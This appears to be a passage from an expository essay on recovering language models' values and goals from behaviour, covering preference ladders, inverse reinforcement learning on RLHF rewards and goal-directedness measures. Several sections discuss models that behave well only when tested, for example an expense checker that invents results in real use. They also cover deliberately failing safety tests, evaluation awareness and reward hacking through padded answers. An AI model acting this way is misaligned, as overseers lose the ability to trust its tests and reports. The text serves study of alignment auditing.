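In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test for small differences. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had the model Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, varying a single property, to make a seven-step "value ladder". People and another model, GPT-5.5, then checked the ladders, and 100 passed. In one ladder, a person is happy for ten minutes, and the steps range from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

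The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. One alternative was that someone saves an alligator from death. If a model prefers stronger happiness to weaker, moving up the ladder should never make it less likely to choose the happiness over the alligator. But *Incoherent Values?* reports, for example, that the model GLM-4.5 became less likely to do so between steps 3 and 4, and again between steps 6 and 7. This can produce a cycle, in which a model chooses step 4 over step 3, step 3 over the alligator, and the alligator over step 4.

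When both options came from the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. When options were compared with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences had no dips. Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1 per cent.

A pass rate of 59.5 per cent looks much worse than the figure of under 1 per cent for cycles, but the sequence test is harder. It compares neighbouring steps on a ladder, which differ only slightly, whereas three outcomes drawn at random usually differ a great deal. A sequence can also fail at any of six steps. If the steps were independent, this pass rate would mean a dip at about one step in twelve.

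A dip does not always indicate a cycle. Suppose that the alligator, step 4 and step 5 have mean utilities of 0, 1 and 1.1, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. The Thurstonian model then predicts that step 4 beats the alligator 76 per cent of the time and step 5 only 64 per cent, even though step 5 has the higher mean utility. A dip contradicts the ranking only if it takes the rate from above a half to below it. Ajayi and colleagues report that most rates were close to 0 or 1, so many of the dips probably did cross a half.

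The measure can also be too easy to pass, because a model that ignores the steps produces a flat sequence, which passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average choices hardly changed along the ladder, and only 58 per cent of its sequences showed a statistically significant upward trend.

Knowing the step still helps predict what a model will choose. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given two random comparisons, one where the ladder option was chosen and one where it was rejected, the formula gave the chosen option the higher probability 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the steps. So the models' choices respond to the size of a benefit, but not reliably enough to give a consistent ranking of similar outcomes.

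The study also found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

### Honesty and kindness

We can also restrict the utility to a few goals in advance, as Abbeel and Ng did with features. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrowed a formula that psychologists developed to explain polite speech in people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately thinks it deserves one star out of five. The language model has to choose what the speaker would say from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

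The formula gives each remark a utility

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation.

Information is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the true rating, and kindness is higher when the listener infers a better rating. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. The speaker is Boltzmann-rational, and the researchers infer the three weights. They also asked each model separately whether a speaker with a given opinion thought the cake was, for example, amazing. This measured what the words meant to the model, so the researchers did not have to infer meanings and goals from the same answers.

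Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that reason before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. Instructions to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted these weights in the expected direction, and by more than similar instructions do in people. In smaller models that Murthy and colleagues trained, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training on human or AI feedback. The starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback or training method.

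The fitted weights predicted new answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Beating random weights is a weak test, since it doesn't show that these three goals explain the answers better than three others would. And because a sentence of instructions can change the weights so much, they describe how a model speaks in a given role, which may not reflect a value it keeps across roles.

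### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists trust revealed preferences, such as purchases, more than stated ones, such as questionnaire answers, because a purchase costs the buyer something. Researchers on language models have borrowed this distinction, but they often apply it to two kinds of answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares a model's response to a general question about a topic such as risk or fairness with its choices in concrete scenarios. It counts the scenario choices as revealed preferences, although they have no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues, more cautiously, called their own forced choices stated preferences.

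Even two kinds of answer from the same model often agree poorly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Gu and co-authors, who found substantial divergence between stated and revealed preferences, and Rozen and co-authors, who found that a model's apparent consistency depended strongly on how they elicited its values.

How closely a model's choices seem to match its stated values also depends on which answers are allowed. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), allowing neutral answers to the general questions substantially raised the correlation between those answers and forced choices in scenarios, because it removed comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models kept choosing "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

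### Do models act on these utilities?

To get closer to studying actions, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is far above chance with many paintings to choose from, and it shows that the utilities predict answers in another format. But the models only named a painting, and they can presumably tell a hypothetical fire from a real one, so their answers may not show what they would do.

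A better way to find out whether a utility guides behaviour is to change the utility and see whether the behaviour changes too. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same forced choices as a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its open-ended answers matched the option with the highest utility 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards, measured against the new utilities. The open-ended answers seem to have partly followed the change, but most did not match the utilities before or after training.

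Games provide a harder test because the result also depends on what another player does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the weight that models give to a partner's payoff, the environment and inequality, once from questionnaire-style decisions and once from strategic games. Every model appeared to give the environment a lot of weight in the questionnaires and much less in the games. The weight on the partner's payoff was also lower in the games, and the weight on inequality was close to zero in both. The models may have had different priorities in the two settings, or the same priorities but played the games badly. Telling these explanations apart requires assumptions about how the models make mistakes, as it does for people.

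*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found such predictable choices, then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments. It reports that outcomes a model reliably prefers fail to work as incentives. This is the clearest sign that a utility can predict a model's choices between outcomes without the model working to increase it.

Some evidence also suggests that preferences affect what models do. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that would lead to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Persisting at a task is closer to pursuing a goal than picking "A" or "B" is. Still, a model can work harder for one charity than another without maximising a single utility across all its tasks. To support the claim that it does maximise one, researchers would have to use the utilities inferred from its forced choices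 to predict what it does in many different tasks where its actions have consequences. They would also have to rule out that it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

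## Can an AI system's goal be recovered from its behaviour?

Researchers have also tried to infer rewards from the ordinary text that language models write, instead of from forced choices. Developers often train these models on a reward function, so researchers can compare the reward they infer with one they already know.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Most work that combines IRL with language models concerns the first step, inferring a reward from people's judgements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys this work and describes writing as an MDP without a reward function. The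 state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one).

An observer of this MDP knows the transitions exactly, because adding a token has only one result. Outcome redistribution can therefore change only the rewards for results that never happen. Potential shaping is still possible. For example, we could give a good answer 10 points when it is finished or spread the same 10 points over its sentences, without changing the ranking of policies.

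### Inferring a reward that researchers already know

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward by IRL. Their inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text. They adjusted the weights so that non-toxic texts got higher rewards than toxic ones, with a larger penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

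The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text in held-out labelled sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Retraining the original models with the inferred rewards cut the smaller model's rate of toxic text from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the original reward. The larger model's rate fell only from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, but the original reward had done little better.

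The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. Both inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly more often than the original classifier did, so the figures measure how well a reward detects toxicity rather than how closely it matches the reward used in training. The researchers also supplied the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text. An auditor who didn't know what the developers had trained a model to do would have to discover that contrast first.

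The inferred reward was clearly not unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved it after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, they show eight versions that classified sentences about equally well but assigned them different rewards. Some gave non-toxic text large positive rewards, while others gave toxic text large negative ones. They regard this variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference. I doubt that, since all eight came from one fitting procedure applied to the same data, and the differences between them contain no information about people.

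Some of the differences also don't matter. If each finished text gets a single reward, subtracting 10 from all of them can turn a reward for harmless text into a penalty for toxic text without changing the best policy. This is the same ambiguity as with the cat that was either attracted to one room or repelled by the other. But reward functions that rank the texts differently could train models that behave differently.

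In another run, the original training had gone badly, and the reward inferred from the smaller model detected toxicity no better than chance. IRL infers a reward from what a model does, whatever its developers intended.

### Explaining what training changed

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to recover five known reward models from the behaviour of a larger language model, Llama-2-7B. Their method uses a feature of RLHF. Developers usually reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from the original model. If training finds the best policy for this combination, the probability of an answer τ to a prompt x is

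π₁(τ | x) ∝ π₀(τ | x) × exp( R(x, τ) / β ),

where π₀ is the original model, π₁ the trained one, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

R(x, τ) = β ln( π₁(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x) ) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number for each prompt. Suppose a model's replies to a complaint were polite 20 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, and rude otherwise. The polite reply's reward must then be higher by about 2.8β. Because of c(x), we can't say whether a polite reply to this complaint has a higher reward than a good answer to some other prompt.

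Beigi and colleagues avoided computing these probabilities directly by training a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also included four of the original model's answers. The network's scores ranked answers much as the known rewards did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained a new model on the inferred reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to those of the first trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so it rated the two almost equally.

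The correlations are evidence that the method can recover a training reward, because they would have been low if training had mainly changed something else. But the equation gives a reward for *any* change in behaviour, so if a fault in the training software had made the model end every answer with a joke, we would infer a reward for jokes.

Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour and say they don't need the exact one. They want to find reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, for example by padding its answers. They split the inferred reward into simpler features and, in one setting, identified 22 that made unusually large contributions to the scores of padded answers. These included needless caveats and restatements. For this they needed about 100 to 500 answers already labelled as hacked, so an auditor would have to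 know roughly what kind of flaw to look for.

### How certain is the inferred reward?

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained mainly to produce less toxic text, and again assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a text's features. They divided the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the prior for the next. For a model with a billion parameters, the distribution was far narrower after five rounds than after one. But the inferred reward was no better at distinguishing the trained model's text from the original model's. Its accuracy was 76.0 per cent after one round and 75.2 per cent after five.

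Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a reduction in non-uniqueness. Some of this narrowing may come from their approximation, which treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. Suppose insults and swear words always occur together in the data, so that we can learn the sum of their two weights but not the difference. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, an exact calculation never brings it below about 0.7, however much text we read. But once the data fix the sum to within about 0.1, the approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.1, even though the data don't determine either weight. How much this matters depends on how strongly the features overlap, and in a language model they probably overlap a lot.

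The uncertainty estimates were still useful as a warning. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the resulting texts from clean ones much better than a toxicity classifier did.

Training a model on the inferred reward was a harder test. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", whereas models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text. The first reward had classified the observed pairs about as well as the final one, but it failed on these fragments, which were presumably rare in the data.

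### Why a model need not pursue its training reward

Even an exact match with the training reward would be only a partial check. The training procedure uses the reward to decide how to change the model's parameters, but the finished model doesn't have to contain it. Training makes whatever produced high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained against toxicity may have learned to avoid hurting people, or only to avoid a list of words. If the training texts never distinguish between the two, both score equally well.

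A system with quite different goals could also score well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that it might behave as its developers want, or deliberately fail a safety test, when this helps it achieve something else. Comparing an inferred reward with the training reward therefore can't establish whether the inferred reward describes the model's goal. A full check would require a model whose goal we knew from some other source. Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

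### Goals that differ only outside tests

Suppose a company uses an AI system to check expense claims. The system can read the receipts, for a reward of 0, or invent the results. We consider two possible reward functions:

| Reward function | Invents results in a test | Invents results in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Behave well | −1 | −1 |
| Behave well when tested | −9 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the system assigns to being in a test. Under the second reward, inventing results has an expected reward of (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p, so the system does it only when p is below 0.1. If p stays above 0.1 in every test, which takes only slight suspicion, both rewards predict perfect behaviour in all of them. An auditor who starts out thinking the first reward is 99 times as probable as the second will still think so after a million tests.

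Detection depends on how many tests the system mistakes for real use. If one test in a hundred is convincing, a system with the second reward has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. If it lost 999 points instead of 9 for being caught, it would invent results only when p was below 0.001, and the auditor would need far more realistic tests.

The same problem arose with the cat's balcony, where the reward could be almost anything because the cat never went there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves limits of this kind for agents whose beliefs may be wrong. One proof constructs a model of the world that matches every observed interaction. Where there are no observations, the model gives one decision the worst possible result and its alternative the best.

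Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The news site Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

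These figures don't show that the model has the second kind of goal, because a model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. It may also mistake real use for a test. If it did this as often as it recognises actual tests, even the goal "behave well when tested" would usually lead it to behave well in real use. The danger comes from the difference between these two rates, which tests alone can't measure.

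### Varied environments and training records

An auditor can learn more by changing the environment. Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate grid mazes one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. They then added a locked door and a key, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

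When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the steps that didn't lead efficiently to the goal, 75 per cent went towards the key. Mazes without keys would never have revealed this behaviour. But we can't tell from this result whether the model values keys or is mistaken about them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with either explanation.

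As we saw, an experimenter who can build any environment can in principle identify an agent's reward almost completely. But that result assumes the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. Each new environment is also a test, so it can't separate the two rewards for the expenses system unless the system mistakes it for real use.

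Knowing how developers trained a model can make some goals more plausible and rule out others. For instance, the model is unlikely to have kept a goal that would have led to low scores throughout training. But the scores depend only on what the model does in training situations, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour there would get the same scores. Which of them the model acquired depends on other things, such as what it had learned earlier. The starting model may even matter more than the final stage of training, as it seemed to in Murthy and colleagues' study of honesty and kindness.

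### Evidence from inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the maze-walking model. A probe is a small network that predicts a particular fact from the numbers a larger model computes as it runs. One probe reconstructed the maze square by square and identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Even in the largest mazes, its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were off by less than two squares on average.

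They used these reconstructed maps to examine the model's mistakes. A model with false beliefs about the maze can take a wrong step while still trying to reach the goal. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent on average were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from false beliefs, but I would give it limited weight. In an open maze, two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal, so a wrong step will often be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's steps also fit the real maze slightly better overall, with 87 per cent correct there and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed maps.

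The results also depend on when we probe the model. After the model had reasoned about its next step, the accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The accuracy of another probe, which predicted that step, rose from 42 to 66 per cent.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers have to alter a map and see whether the model moves differently to show that the map guides behaviour. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues altered single layers at the positions where their probes had worked, but this had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain other positions.

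This evidence also falls short of identifying the model's goal. The probes were designed to find where the model represented the square it had been instructed to reach, so they would not have found a goal that nobody had thought to look for. An auditor of the expenses system would want to find whatever represents "this is a test", switch it off and watch what the system does. This could supply the observation that ordinary tests can't, but only if the auditor has found the right representation and switching it off has the intended effect.

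### A goal or just a pattern?

Even if a fitted reward predicts a system's behaviour well, the system may not pursue a goal, because many things without goals are also predictable. We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but Newton's laws predict its path better.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. A "device" in their sense is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" is something that mostly takes the best action for some goal. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

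P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / ( P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ).

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal, while a device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it.

| Movement of the triangle | Better explanation | How many times as probable |
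|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Device | More than 200 million |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 100,000 |
| Moves at random | Device | About 12 |

The slow route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it contains many more steps, which the simple devices considered explain badly. Random movement is classed as a device only because the only other category is agent. Orseau and colleagues call these probabilities subjective because they depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. The experimenters could also choose the triangle's moves, so an "agent" result doesn't necessarily mean that the triangle itself had a goal.

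If we allow every possible program as a device and count only its length, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent. The degenerate explanations of Hugh's behaviour depended on a similar constant. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, which increases the penalty for describing an agent as a device. A thermostat remains a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

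MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two categories with a scale. For a given utility function, they find the level of rationality at which a Boltzmann-like model best predicts the system's choices, and then measure how much better its predictions are than random guessing. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and chooses the side with the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The score is

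0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Any system measured against an outcome it can't affect also scores 0. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and neither does reversing it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. We can therefore infer from the score that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it.

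The highest-scoring utility may also not be the one behind the behaviour. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for an agent rewarded for reaching any square in a goal area. As they enlarged the area, the score for this reward fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. But the best-fitting utility found by their algorithm still scored high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its real reward did.

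Measuring a system against its own actions gives a meaningless score, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum. A reward like the one that made Hugh a greedy optimiser predicts its actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model against the text it writes. The rewards that Joselowitz, Beigi and Bou and their colleagues inferred are all functions of that text. If such a reward fits well, it captures what the model tends to write, and it may still be useful for finding flaws or training another model. To learn whether the model pursues a goal, we would have to look at effects beyond the text, such as whether a program it wrote works or whether a customer gets a refund.

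A model may fail at such tasks because it lacks skill, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose we test a model separately on adding figures and spotting missing receipts, and the results lead us to expect 95 correct reports in 100. If it produces only 80, the difference suggests that it isn't fully using these abilities. Most of the models in the study, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead proposes testing whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse rewards, meaning rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

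All these measures depend on the situations in which we observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them into different surroundings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, behavioural measures run into trouble when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

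MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one may predict it only in the circumstances we fitted it to. We could test this by fitting a goal to the triangle's route, moving the balloon and predicting the new route before watching it. A list of reactions fitted to the old route would probably fail to predict the new one. For the expenses system, the change that matters is from testing to real use, so we would have to make the prediction before deployment and then check the system's reports against the receipts.
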